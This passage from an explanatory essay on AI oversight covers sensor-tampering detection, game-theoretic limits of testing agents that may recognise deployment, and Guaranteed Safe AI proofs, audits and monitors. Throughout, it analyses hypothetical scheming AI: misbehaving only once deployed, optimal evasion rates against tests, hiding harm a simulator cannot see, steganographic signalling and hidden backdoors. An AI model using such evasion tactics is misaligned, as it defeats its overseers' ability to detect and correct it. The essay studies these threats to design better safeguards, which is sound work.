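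In one example, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. After the swap it stays the same because the robber built a convincing copy. To put this more formally, let $f(x)$ measure how strongly the predictor shows a safe diamond for input $x$, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average over the normal cases. For a new input $x^*$, researchers want to know how much of the difference

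$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that explain ordinary variation, and how much from something new. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. This method looks for unusual processing, which can also occur on an input that seems quite normal.

A small test case uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Two sensors lie 50 cells apart along a diagonal. In every training case, a moving pattern called a glider passes the first sensor and reaches the second 200 steps later. Two gliders with the right timing would produce the same readings. A successful detector should distinguish the single glider from the pair by examining the model that predicts the readings.

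The hard part is deciding what counts as the same reason. If the vault's AI stops a new kind of robbery with a new kind of machine, the diamond is safe but the mechanism is unfamiliar. A strict detector would raise a false alarm here, but loosening it might let tampering through. Critics add that a scheming AI may have behaved well in training only because that served its aims, so when it later does harm, it is arguably acting for the same reason as before.

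One suggested repair is to delete half of a plan's steps and check whether the cameras still agree, because half-finished tampering tends to look incoherent. If the full plan fools two cameras, the shortened one may leave one camera showing the diamond and the other showing an empty pedestal. Deleting half the steps of an honest plan might let the thief succeed, but the cameras would still agree. The repair fails if the thief is also attacking the cameras. Deleting half the steps of an honest plan that defends both cameras would leave one undefended, and the pictures would again disagree.

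### A composite number that passes for a prime

The proposal assumes that someone can tell the two mechanisms apart by examining the predictor. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano uses an old test for prime numbers to show how this could fail. To run the Fermat test on a number $n$, pick a random $a$ smaller than $n$ and check whether

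$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n,$$

which means that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. Most composite numbers fail for some choice of $a$, but a rare few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice.

The smallest Carmichael number is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. Fermat's little theorem says that if $p$ is prime and doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $p$. For the three factors of 561, $p - 1$ is 2, 10 and 16, and 560 happens to be a multiple of each:

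$$560 = 2 \times 280 = 10 \times 56 = 16 \times 35.$$

So $a^{560}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of the factors 3, 11 and 17 that doesn't divide $a$, and multiplying by $a$ gives $a^{561} \equiv a$. If a factor does divide $a$, both sides leave remainder 0. The two sides therefore leave the same remainder when divided by 3, 11 or 17, and so also when divided by 561. A prime passes the test because it has no smaller factors, while 561 passes because 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a factor of 561. Repeating the test with other values of $a$ never distinguishes 561 from a prime.

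Such coincidences are rare among random numbers but can be common among the results of a search. Suppose someone wants a prime whose digits add up to 12. No such prime exists, because any number with that digit sum is divisible by 3. A search that treats any number that passes the Fermat test as prime will return 561. Similarly, if few plans protect the diamond and many fake the camera footage, a search for good footage will mostly find plans that fake it.

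The Rabin–Miller test, which is stronger, catches 561. It uses the fact that, modulo a prime $n$, only 1 and $-1$ square to 1. But $2^{140}$ leaves remainder 67 when divided by 561, and $67^2 = 4489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$, so 561 is not prime. Christiano worries that training might find something like the Fermat test without finding anything like Rabin–Miller. Humanity was in that position until the 1970s, and there is no obvious automatic way to turn the weaker test into the stronger one.

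If a predictor represented safe diamonds the way the Fermat test represents primes, it would contain no hidden answer to extract. Rewarding honest answers would fail because training can't teach a distinction that no efficient procedure can make. Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, would fail for the same reason. Debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge, would also fail if the best plans depended on such a predictor. Christiano finds this very strange because the AI would competently fool its owners without "knowing" it.

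He gave about a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms can be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He knew of no clear case of two distinct mechanisms that nobody can efficiently distinguish, which supports the idea, and there are good tests even for prime numbers. But the claim would cover every possible computation, and failing to find counterexamples is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

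### Sensors that nobody fools by accident

Christiano suggests a fallback in case the general claim is false. Engineers would make the sensors so robust that random or merely competent actions almost never fool them. Any plan that did fool them would have to come from a process that was in some sense "trying" to. That process should treat tampering differently from honest work, so researchers could look for the difference in the planner even if the predictor didn't contain it.

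The second step is the weak one, as Christiano acknowledges. If a predictor can foresee success without distinguishing how it comes about, a planner might also propose successful plans without distinguishing how they succeed. The laboratory AI that got around its reviewers through a series of ordinary problem-solving steps would be an example. A planner could also propose building a separate machine to do the tampering, a proposal simple enough to arise by accident no matter how robust the sensors are.

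The fallback looks more promising against deliberate concealment than against blind search. By definition, a deliberate concealer responds to whether the damp would show, so the distinction exists somewhere in the planner. But researchers would still have to find it, and a planner with hostile aims might make that difficult.

### What became of the programme

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since tried to make parts of this argument precise. *A computational no-coincidence principle* considers reversible circuits that work on strings of $3n$ bits. A circuit is reversible if its input can always be recovered from its output. In some of these circuits, no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. This would be an enormous coincidence in a random circuit, because there are $2^{2n}$ inputs ending in $n$ zeros and each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving such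 an output. About $2^n$ of them should therefore do so, which is about a thousand when $n = 10$.

The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a reasonably short explanation that a fast program can check. The program must also reject every proposed explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits, because otherwise a program that accepted everything would qualify. If true, the conjecture would support the idea that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. It would not show how to find that explanation, or how to decide whether a new case has the same explanation.

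In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved to a narrower goal, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. By 2026 ARC had mostly paused work on the anomaly-detection proposal. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody had managed to turn the proposal into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, so nobody has proved or refuted it.

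That report also gives a reason why studying a finished simulator or planner may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, inspecting them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to monitor training and record each new structure as it forms. A judge who previews a plan using a finished world model from an untrusted source would have missed the best chance to understand that model, which is during training.

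Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' labour obsolete. He thinks good explanations of networks very likely exist, but that the odds of finding them being practical are less than even. The original answer to the diamond problem was to define goals by the causes of good observations. This approach has had little recent work because finding explanations at all is the bottleneck.

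### Tests that an agent can't tell from reality

The game-theoretic work assumes that evaluators can run an agent in simulated situations and watch what it does. They don't need access to its internals. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) models an AI company that deploys a coding assistant only if it passes every test. A misaligned assistant has the goal of writing insecure code once deployed. It knows how the testing works, but it can't tell a test from real use and doesn't remember earlier tests.

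An agent in this position can't follow the plan "behave in tests, misbehave afterwards". It has to choose one probability $p$ of misbehaving and apply it every time. The chance that it passes $n$ tests and then misbehaves on its first real task is

$$F(p) = p(1-p)^n.$$

To find the agent's best choice, differentiate:

$$F'(p) = (1-p)^{n-1}\,\big[1 - (n+1)p\big].$$

This is zero at $p = 1/(n+1)$, so whatever the agent does, its chance of success is at most

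$$F_{\max} = \frac{1}{n+1}\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^n.$$

The agent's chance of passing every test and then misbehaving is at most 25 per cent with one test, 3.5 per cent with ten and 0.37 per cent with 100. Most of this improvement comes from making the agent more cautious. An agent using its best strategy passes one test half the time, and its chance of passing all of them falls only to about 37 per cent as tests are added, but to do this well it must misbehave very rarely. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the two effects of testing screening, which catches misaligned agents, and discipline, which makes the uncaught ones behave.

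In one of their examples, the evaluator runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with probability 4/5. The agent gets 10 for misbehaving in deployment, 1 for behaving well there and nothing if it fails a test. If it behaves well with probability $x$ each time, its expected payoff is $(10 - 9x)(0.2 + 0.16x + 0.64x^2)$, which is highest at about $x = 0.55$. Without tests, it would always misbehave.

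Testing can deter misconduct completely if the agent gains something from behaving well in deployment. Let $u$ be the value of that gain, where successful misconduct is worth 1. Kovařík and colleagues' formula for the best $p$ then implies that, with $n$ tests, the agent never misbehaves if $u$ is at least $1/(n+1)$. With 100 tests, a gain worth 1 per cent of the value of successful misconduct is enough.

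The limits above apply to a single real task. With 1,000 tests and 10,000 real uses, an agent that gets nothing from good behaviour would misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks. It would have about a 37 per cent chance of passing the tests, and if it passed, it would introduce about ten security flaws in real use. A system in constant use therefore needs far more testing than one that makes a single decision.

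### When the agent recognises deployment

If the agent can always tell a test from deployment, it behaves in every test and misbehaves once deployed, so its chance of passing them all and then misbehaving is 100 per cent, however many tests there are. Memory can have the same effect, since an agent that knows there are ten tests and remembers taking ten knows that the next task is real. Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests and lowered emissions during them, and language models already recognise some of the tests they are given.

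Occasional recognition is enough to do much of the damage. Kovařík and colleagues consider an agent that sometimes sees a sign that could appear only in deployment. If it sees one with probability $Q$ and otherwise misbehaves with probability $p$, its chance of success on one real task is

$$(1-p)^n\,\big[Q + (1-Q)p\big].$$

Once $Q$ reaches $1/(n+1)$, the best value of $p$ is zero. The agent behaves perfectly until it sees the sign, so it passes every test and succeeds with probability $Q$. The table shows how much a sign that appears in 1 per cent of deployments increases the agent's chance of success.

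| Number of tests | Agent never recognises deployment | Agent recognises 1% of deployments | Agent always recognises deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.37% | 1% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.037% | 1% | 100% |

In the middle column, running more than about 100 tests achieves nothing further. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester who samples situations from the present would never see it misbehave.

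Signs that appear only in tests are less useful to the agent. Suppose it recognises each test 95 per cent of the time but never recognises deployment. With ten tests, its best strategy is to misbehave whenever it sees no sign, which succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. With 100 tests, its best chance of success falls to about 7 per cent, because it is likely to miss the signs in some tests and may misbehave in them. Adding tests helps against this kind of sign, so an evaluator needs to know which kind the agent can see.

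Testing an agent in many scenarios creates another opening for concealment because, as Tewolde and colleagues note, the agent may behave perfectly in one scenario in the hope of misbehaving in another. An autonomous car, for example, might drive well in every city test and then misbehave on the motorway. Calculating the agent's best strategy also gets difficult, because the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases efficiently. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer failed to finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 decision points and outcomes. Faster methods found good strategies but can settle on a poor one, so an evaluator who uses them to calculate how much harm an agent could do may get a figure that is too low.

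### Simulating an agent and simulating a plan

In all these games the evaluator simulates the agent, which makes a new choice in every run, but a preview usually simulates a finished plan. When the judge runs the building's heating schedule through the twin, the planner has already made its choice, so repeating the run doesn't sample a new choice with probability $p$.

Repeated previews can still reveal harms that depend on chance. If the twin draws different weather for each run, and a schedule leaves some rooms cold in 5 per cent of runs, the chance that 100 runs all miss the problem is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. But the twin never shows damp, so 100 runs are certain to miss damp walls. A judge who initially gave the schedule a 10 per cent chance of wetting the walls should still give it 10 per cent after 100 clean previews, because harmful and harmless schedules would both pass.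 Similarly, the composite number 561 passes the Fermat test for primes whatever value of $a$ the tester picks. Detecting the damp requires a different simulator, such as a sound over-approximation, which allows every outcome that can really happen.

Kovařík and colleagues include this situation in their model as a third action besides complying and openly misbehaving. The agent can "pretend", which means doing whatever harm the evaluator has no chance of detecting. A misaligned agent then never complies, because pretending looks the same and gains it more. By the earlier formula, the agent never risks open harm if hidden harm is worth at least $1/(n+1)$ as much to it. With 100 tests, it will settle for hidden harm worth only 1 per cent as much. More testing therefore reduces the harm that the evaluator can see, but gives a hostile agent more reason to choose harm that the evaluator cannot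 detect.

Unlike an agent, a fixed plan such as a list of damper settings can't detect deployment, because nothing in it responds to its surroundings. This protection is lost if the plan contains conditions. For example, a schedule that closes the dampers whenever a thermometer's readings flicker could behave perfectly in a twin whose simulated readings are too smooth, then misbehave in the real building. To rule this out, a judge must either reject plans with such conditions or check every branch.

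The screening result can still apply to the planner. Suppose the judge sends it many requests for schedules and secretly checks $n$ of the answers with a richer twin that models moisture. If the planner can't tell which requests are audited and doesn't remember earlier ones, it must, like the coding assistant, hide damp with the same probability every time. Its chance of passing all the audits and then getting a damp schedule into the real building is again at most 3.5 per cent for ten audits and 0.37 per cent for 100. The limit covers only the harms that the richer twin represents, so it may not cover compressor wear.

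## What a preview guarantees whatever the planner wants

Audits limit how often a hostile planner can hide a harm that the auditor knows how to look for. In a stronger kind of check, the simulator returns a set of everything that could happen under the plan, rather than a single forecast, and the judge approves the plan only if the set contains none of the harms listed as unacceptable. If the set includes everything that could happen, none of those harms can occur under an approved plan, regardless of who wrote it or why.

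### A proof that leaves out motives

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of designs that work like this. Each has a world model, a specification and a verifier that produces a proof other people can check. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of allowing too many possible outcomes.

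For a plan $\pi$, let $R(\pi)$ be the set of outcomes that can really happen, $M(\pi)$ the set that the model allows, and $B$ the set that the specification lists as unacceptable. The argument has two premises:

$$R(\pi) \subseteq M(\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad M(\pi) \cap B = \emptyset.$$

The first premise is that the model allows every outcome that can really happen. The second is that nothing the model allows is unacceptable. Together they imply that no outcome that can really happen is unacceptable. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner found the plan, so the conclusion holds whether the planner was trying to cut costs, trying to cause harm, or choosing at random.

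An ordinary digital twin fails the first premise because it returns one forecast, which the real building will almost never match exactly. A model that satisfies the premise is a sound over-approximation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, which can be true even though the model gives no exact temperature.

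The argument also works if the model holds a set of probability distributions instead of a set of outcomes. If the true distribution is in the set, and every distribution in the set gives the unacceptable outcomes a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, then their true probability is at most $\varepsilon$. Ammann favours such sets because they can combine quantities whose probabilities are known with others to which nobody can assign probabilities.

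Missing information makes a sound model reject more plans, so it causes false alarms instead of hidden damage. If the building's model had no information about moisture, it would have to treat any amount as possible, and would therefore reject every schedule until someone supplied a limit.

The planner can even write the proof itself, because a separate program checks it, as in Dalrymple's designs. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, calls this program a gatekeeper in a comment under Ammann's post. Checking a proof takes little computation even when finding one is very hard. A correct checker rejects false proofs, so a dishonest planner gains nothing by submitting one.

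### Bounding moisture instead of predicting it

To apply this to the building, engineers can put a ceiling on moisture without forecasting it. Let $c$ be the water vapour in the indoor air, in grams per cubic metre, and $c_{\text{out}}$ the vapour in the outdoor air. The building holds $V$ cubic metres of air, takes in $Q$ cubic metres of fresh air an hour, and releases $G$ grams of vapour an hour from people, kitchens, cleaning and drying materials. Then, roughly,

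$$V\frac{dc}{dt} = Q\,(c_{\text{out}} - c) + G.$$

A forecast would need the value of $G$ at every hour, whereas a bound needs only its maximum. Suppose $G$ is never above 8,000 grams an hour. Outdoor air at 0 °C can hold about 5 grams of vapour per cubic metre, so $c_{\text{out}}$ is at most 5 on a freezing day. Let $Q_{\min}$ be the lowest flow of fresh air anywhere in the schedule, and set the ceiling at

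$$c^* = 5 + \frac{8{,}000}{Q_{\min}}.$$

If the vapour reached $c^*$, the fresh air would remove at least 8,000 grams an hour more than it brought in, and the building would add at most 8,000, so the level could not rise further. Air that starts below the ceiling therefore stays below it for as long as the freezing weather and the other limits hold, whether the schedule runs for two days or two months. A preview that stops too early is then no longer a problem. Engineers call this kind of argument a barrier certificate, and the May 2026 thesis of Dalrymple's programme at ARIA lists barrier functions among the kinds of proof the programme aims to support.

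The remaining numbers are made up. Suppose the plant supplies 10,000 cubic metres of air an hour, and the walls stay dry as long as the room air holds no more than 8 grams of vapour per cubic metre. Keeping the ceiling at or below 8 requires at least 2,667 cubic metres of fresh air an hour, about 27 per cent of the supply. The planner's schedule, with 10 per cent fresh air, has a ceiling of 13, so the judge rejects it. A schedule with 30 per cent has a ceiling of 7.7 and passes.

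To give this guarantee, the judge must reject many schedules that would have done no harm. If the building really releases only 4,000 grams an hour, 13 per cent fresh air would keep the walls dry and, by the earlier heating calculation, cut the work of the heating coil by about 34 per cent compared with 30 per cent fresh air. The lowest setting that the judge can approve, 27 per cent, saves only about 7 per cent. If engineers could show by measurement that the building never releases more than 5,000 grams an hour, the limit would fall to 17 per cent fresh air and the saving would rise to about 27 per cent. But the proof would then depend on that measurement staying true.

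Ammann accepts the same trade-off in biology. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pairing could let the virus in. That would take far less work than simulating an infected body, but would also rule out some gene therapies.

### What the proof leaves open to attack

A saboteur who knows the moisture model would look for a schedule that breaks one of its assumptions. The limit of 8 grams depends on the coldest wall surface staying at about 11 °C. Air at that temperature can hold about 10 grams, so it is at most 80 per cent saturated. If the schedule leaves one corner room unheated at weekends, its walls might cool to 5 °C, where air can hold only about 6.8 grams. Water would then condense on them even though the vapour level stayed within the limit. Engineers might have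 tested the model against 1,000 ordinary schedules and found no mistake, because those schedules all heated every room.

The first premise must therefore hold for every plan the planner could submit. A model that is sound for 99 per cent of possible plans offers little protection against an adversary that can search for the other 1 per cent. Backup systems have the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two safeguards each fail at most once in $n$ cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in $n^2$ cases. With $n = 100$, that is once in 10,000. But the independence holds for accidents, whereas a planner that knows both safeguards can look for a plan that defeats both at once.

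It also matters who writes the model. Ammann opposes handing the job entirely to AI, because a scheming AI could build in errors it could later exploit. She wants narrow AI tools to help human experts write models that people can still read and audit.

A plan could also pass the check while causing a harm that nobody listed, such as wear on the compressors. Ammann replies that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value, since it can set a range of conditions known to be acceptable and forbid the rest. That is easier for damp and temperature than for consequences nobody has thought about.

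Finally, the plan that runs may differ from the plan in the proof. Suppose the verifier reads the number 30 in a schedule as the percentage of fresh air, while the building's management system reads it as the angle of a damper. The proof could be correct and still give no protection. The guarantee assumes the worst about the planner, but it also assumes that the executor is trustworthy, which someone has to establish in practice. Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI ask how the owner of a DNA synthesis machine could know that a proof describes the actual machine, which might have a hidden circuit or manufacturing defect. Ammann answers that cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular system, but concedes that the hardware must also be safe from tampering.

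### What clean test runs establish

Sampling is much easier than proof. The judge draws random scenarios, such as different sequences of weather and occupancy, and runs the plan in each. If the plan fails in a fraction $q$ of all scenarios, it passes $n$ independent runs with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence:

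$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 clean runs, the upper limit on a plan's failure rate is about 1 per cent, because a plan with a higher rate would fail at least one of the 300 runs more than 95 per cent of the time.

Like the proof, this calculation doesn't depend on the planner's motives. But a hostile planner can choose a plan that fails very rarely in tests. The table gives the chance that such a plan passes every run.

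| How often the fault appears | 300 runs | 1,000 runs | 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scenario in 100 | 4.9% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 1 scenario in 1,000 | 74% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 scenario in 10,000 | 97% | 90% | 5% |

If each scenario stands for one day, a fault that appears in one scenario in 10,000 would occur in a single building about once in 27 years. If an owner used the same plan in 1,000 buildings with independent conditions, it would occur in one of them about every ten days.

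Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is generous, since a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still cover a million miles without one 37 per cent of the time. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take three million miles without an intervention. They add that the result could stop holding if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

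The bound also depends on when the judge draws the scenarios. If the planner knows the 300 weather sequences in advance, it can write a schedule that keeps the dampers open in those 300 and closes them in any other weather. The judge must therefore draw them after the plan is fixed. Resubmission also weakens the test. A plan that fails in 1 per cent of scenarios has a 4.9 per cent chance of passing 300 fresh runs, but a planner that submits 20 such plans has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Raising the number of runs to about 600 brings that chance back to 5 per cent.

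The scenarios must also match reality. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the world. The real failure rate is then at most $q + \delta$, so with 300 clean runs the limit is 1 per cent plus $\delta$. More runs reduce $q$ but not $\delta$. If the simulator leaves out damp, $\delta$ can be as large as the probability of damp.

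Sampling also fails when someone has deliberately made a trigger hard to find. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a developer could give an AI model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know the trigger. A heating plan that included a small neural network could contain such a backdoor, and random scenarios would almost never set it off.

### Limiting what the planner can choose

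People can also limit the planner's freedom of choice. Suppose a trusted source, such as a simple program or a team of engineers, draws up $N$ plans and the planner may only pick one. Each plan has a probability $p$ of doing harm that the preview would miss. In the worst case the planner can recognise a harmful plan and always picks one if it can. It succeeds only if the list contains one, so

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; P(\text{at least one of the } N \text{ plans is harmful}) \;\le\; Np.$$

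With 1,024 plans and $p$ at one in a million, the risk is at most about 0.1 per cent. The plans need not be independent of one another, but the planner must have no influence over the source.

Picking one plan from 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no decisions, or ten bits of information. Each further bit doubles the bound on risk. At 20 bits the bound exceeds 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. A planner that writes its own schedule, with one of ten damper settings for each hour of a day, chooses from $10^{24}$ schedules, which takes about 80 bits. The bounds for repeated choices add up, so a planner that picks from a new list of 1,024 every day for a year has a risk bound of 37 per cent.

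The hard part is establishing $p$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a source produces hidden harm less than once in a million plans, engineers would have to examine about three million of its plans, using a method that can detect what the twin leaves out, and find no harm. With 300 clean examinations, they could show only that the rate is below 1 per cent, and the bound for a list of 100 would be 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. A more realistic arrangement might be 3,000 clean examinations and a list of ten, which gives a bound of 1 per cent.

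Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, applies the same arithmetic to an agent that nobody suspects of malice. It ranks plans from a trusted source by score, then picks at random from the top fraction $f$ instead of taking the best. This makes any plan at most $1/f$ times as likely as it was under the source, so the expected harm is also at most $1/f$ times as large. With $f = 1/1{,}024$, the bound is again 1,024 times $p$. In the earlier example of 1,000 heating schedules, a random pick from the 100 with the largest savings has a little over half the expected damp of the schedule with the largest saving. But trusted code has to make the random choice. If a hostile planner makes it, only the weaker bound for a free choice from the list holds.

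Ammann is concerned about steganography, which means hiding a message in something that looks innocent. An AI that can choose among 1,024 equally good designs can send ten bits to an accomplice through its choice. She proposes proving that a solution is both correct and the only one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it can send at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, she would accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

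In the building, the judge could ask for the cheapest schedule that meets the specification, with a fixed rule to break ties. The saboteur would then have to submit the same schedule as an honest planner, or none. But if the twin has no moisture variable, that schedule may still wet the walls. Requiring a unique schedule removes the planner's freedom to conceal a harm but does not reduce simulator exploitation. The planner's remaining choice, whether to submit the schedule at all, can matter too, since if it declines on the coldest night of the year, the building must rely on whatever fallback its owners have prepared.

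### Short horizons, monitors and backup controllers

Over-approximations tend to get looser the further ahead they extend. If the range of possible temperatures in a model widens by 5 per cent an hour, it is about ten times as wide after two days and useless after two months. One answer is to approve plans for only a short time. When that time runs out, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the AI passes a new check.

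A backup controller makes the check easier still. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an untrusted advanced controller with a simple, cautious one. At each step, a verifier checks at least two steps ahead. It only has to show that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. If the advanced controller is about to put the system in a state from which it couldn't recover, the cautious one takes over.

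A runtime monitor compares sensor readings with the range the model allows. A reading outside that range proves that the model is wrong, and the system can then fall back on the cautious controller. In the building, the system might open the dampers to 30 per cent fresh air as soon as a humidity sensor goes above the calculated ceiling. Ammann offers monitoring as an extra layer of defence for when the model doesn't match the world.

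These measures work well when trouble shows quickly and someone can undo it, but they can miss slow harm. Suppose a sensor in the wall is accurate to two percentage points, and the planner's schedule raises the moisture there by 0.1 points a day. A monitor that bases each day's forecast on the previous day's reading will never detect a gap larger than the sensor's normal error. A monitor that keeps the original forecast will detect one after about three weeks, soon enough if mould takes two months. Both need a sensor in the right place. Short approvals have the same weakness, because a series of two-day checks will catch gradual damp only if each check starts from a measured value for the wall.

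The warning can come too late to prevent irreversible harm. Opening the dampers dries the air but doesn't remove mould that has already grown, and no controller can undo a burst pipe. The verifier also uses the same model to judge whether a state is recoverable. If the model has no variable for mould, every state looks recoverable, and the cautious controller never takes over.

### The dispute over feasibility

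The debate is about whether anyone can build a model that satisfies the first premise for the dangers that matter. Nobody in it disputes the proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the boldest claim, that the only way to guarantee safe control of artificial general intelligence is to build AI that provably meets human requirements. They expected building such AI to become technically feasible soon.

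Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replied that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also objected that large neural networks have far too many weights for formal tools to handle. Ammann largely agrees about the weights, but says the guarantees concern the world model and the system's outputs, so nobody has to verify the network that wrote the plan.

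Other critics point to the record of formal methods in engineering. NASA's engineers used a formal tool to check a system in the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could find design errors in the computer system, but it gave no assurance that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for around a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of it. Despite heavy investment, self-driving cars still come with no proof that they won't crash.

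The same critics argue that the gravest threats are too complex to model. They think predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann's protein check is a direct answer to this, since a bound can leave out most of the body. She admits that the wider defence system she would build around it is beyond present capabilities. In a comment on her post, Omohundro suggests a more modest proof for the DNA machines that he and Tegmark had proposed. A safety board would approve a list of harmless sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine can't make anything else. This is again a limit on choice, and it leaves the hard biological judgement to the board.

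Another objection is that caution can't replace understanding. If the specification forbids any program that exploits an unknown software flaw, a model that can't tell such a program from an ordinary one must reject both, so nobody could run any code. To approve useful programs, the model might have to understand software nearly as well as the AI that wrote them. Defenders reply that the model needs to predict only the variables in the specification, just as engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the whole climate. Critics answer that those few variables may depend on almost anything else. The building example supports both positions. A simple balance between fresh air and vapour gives a useful bound, but the figure of 8,000 grams an hour depends on what the occupants do, and no law of physics prevents them from filling the rooms with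 wet laundry.

Ammann accepts limits of this kind. She thinks the approach suits areas with solid science and no dominant chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds answered in a comment that advocates retreat to closed, well-understood areas when they discuss feasibility, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that the method is important. This is a fair criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's original claim. It is weaker against Ammann's narrower claim, although she too presents the approach as a way to use AI systems that people could no longer safely deal with directly.

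He also called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build over-approximations that are both sound and useful, and thought that monitoring would be pointless for someone who really had a guarantee. But monitoring has a use, because the proof holds only if the model includes everything that can happen, and a monitor can reveal that it doesn't. Still, a guarantee that needs a monitor in case it is wrong is weaker than the word suggests, and one sympathetic researcher in the same discussion called the name a misnomer.

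New evidence has since appeared in the dispute over whether AI will help in time. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that success rates for automatic verification rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. When AI models had to write both a program and its proof from a specification, they succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in one formal language, 44 per cent in a second and 27 per cent in a third. The critics had already conceded that AI would get better at finding proofs. They had doubts about the models and specifications, and Ammann agrees that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

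A sceptic and a supporter have bet on this question. The sceptic staked $10,000 against the supporter's $1,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody would have produced at least three copies of a mechanical lock whose design is formally verified to be impossible to pick. If such a lock exists by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Although a lock is far simpler than a building, onlookers immediately looked for gaps in the specification. They asked what counts as picking, and whether a purpose-built device that does something unexpected to the mechanism would qualify.

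### What Safeguarded AI had demonstrated by 2026

Dalrymple's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA was the largest planned test of these ideas. According to its funding page, the programme's success depends on showing that the gatekeeper works in a safety-critical setting. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine research teams received funding in April 2025 to develop methods for such settings.

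ARIA then cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning for a general gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary AI development was likely to supply the necessary abilities anyway, and that he probably would not have found a suitable team. ARIA also dropped a second round of funding for physical applications, but let the first-round teams finish their work. One of those teams, which studies pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes. It is still working with companies to build and test a system.

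By 2026 the programme had produced theory, software tools and early models, but according to its public account, it had yet to demonstrate a safeguarded AI in a critical domain. Dalrymple's programme now focuses on computer security, where it is paying £22 million for eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code in Android phones. The American defence research agency DARPA set a good precedent between 2012 and 2017, when it funded verified flight-control software, some of it for a helicopter with a crew, that expert attackers failed to break. Ammann plans to have an independent team attack the new projects' work in every eight-week cycle.

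ARIA did not cite a failure of the method as a reason for the change, but the change postpones the test that matters most for a preview of physical plans. Software is a favourable case for the inclusion premise because engineers can inspect the code they are modelling line by line, which nobody can do with the inside of a damp wall. The programme is due to end in 2027, and its directors have not yet decided whether to fund another round of applications before then.

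## Experiments with planners that have no intent to deceive

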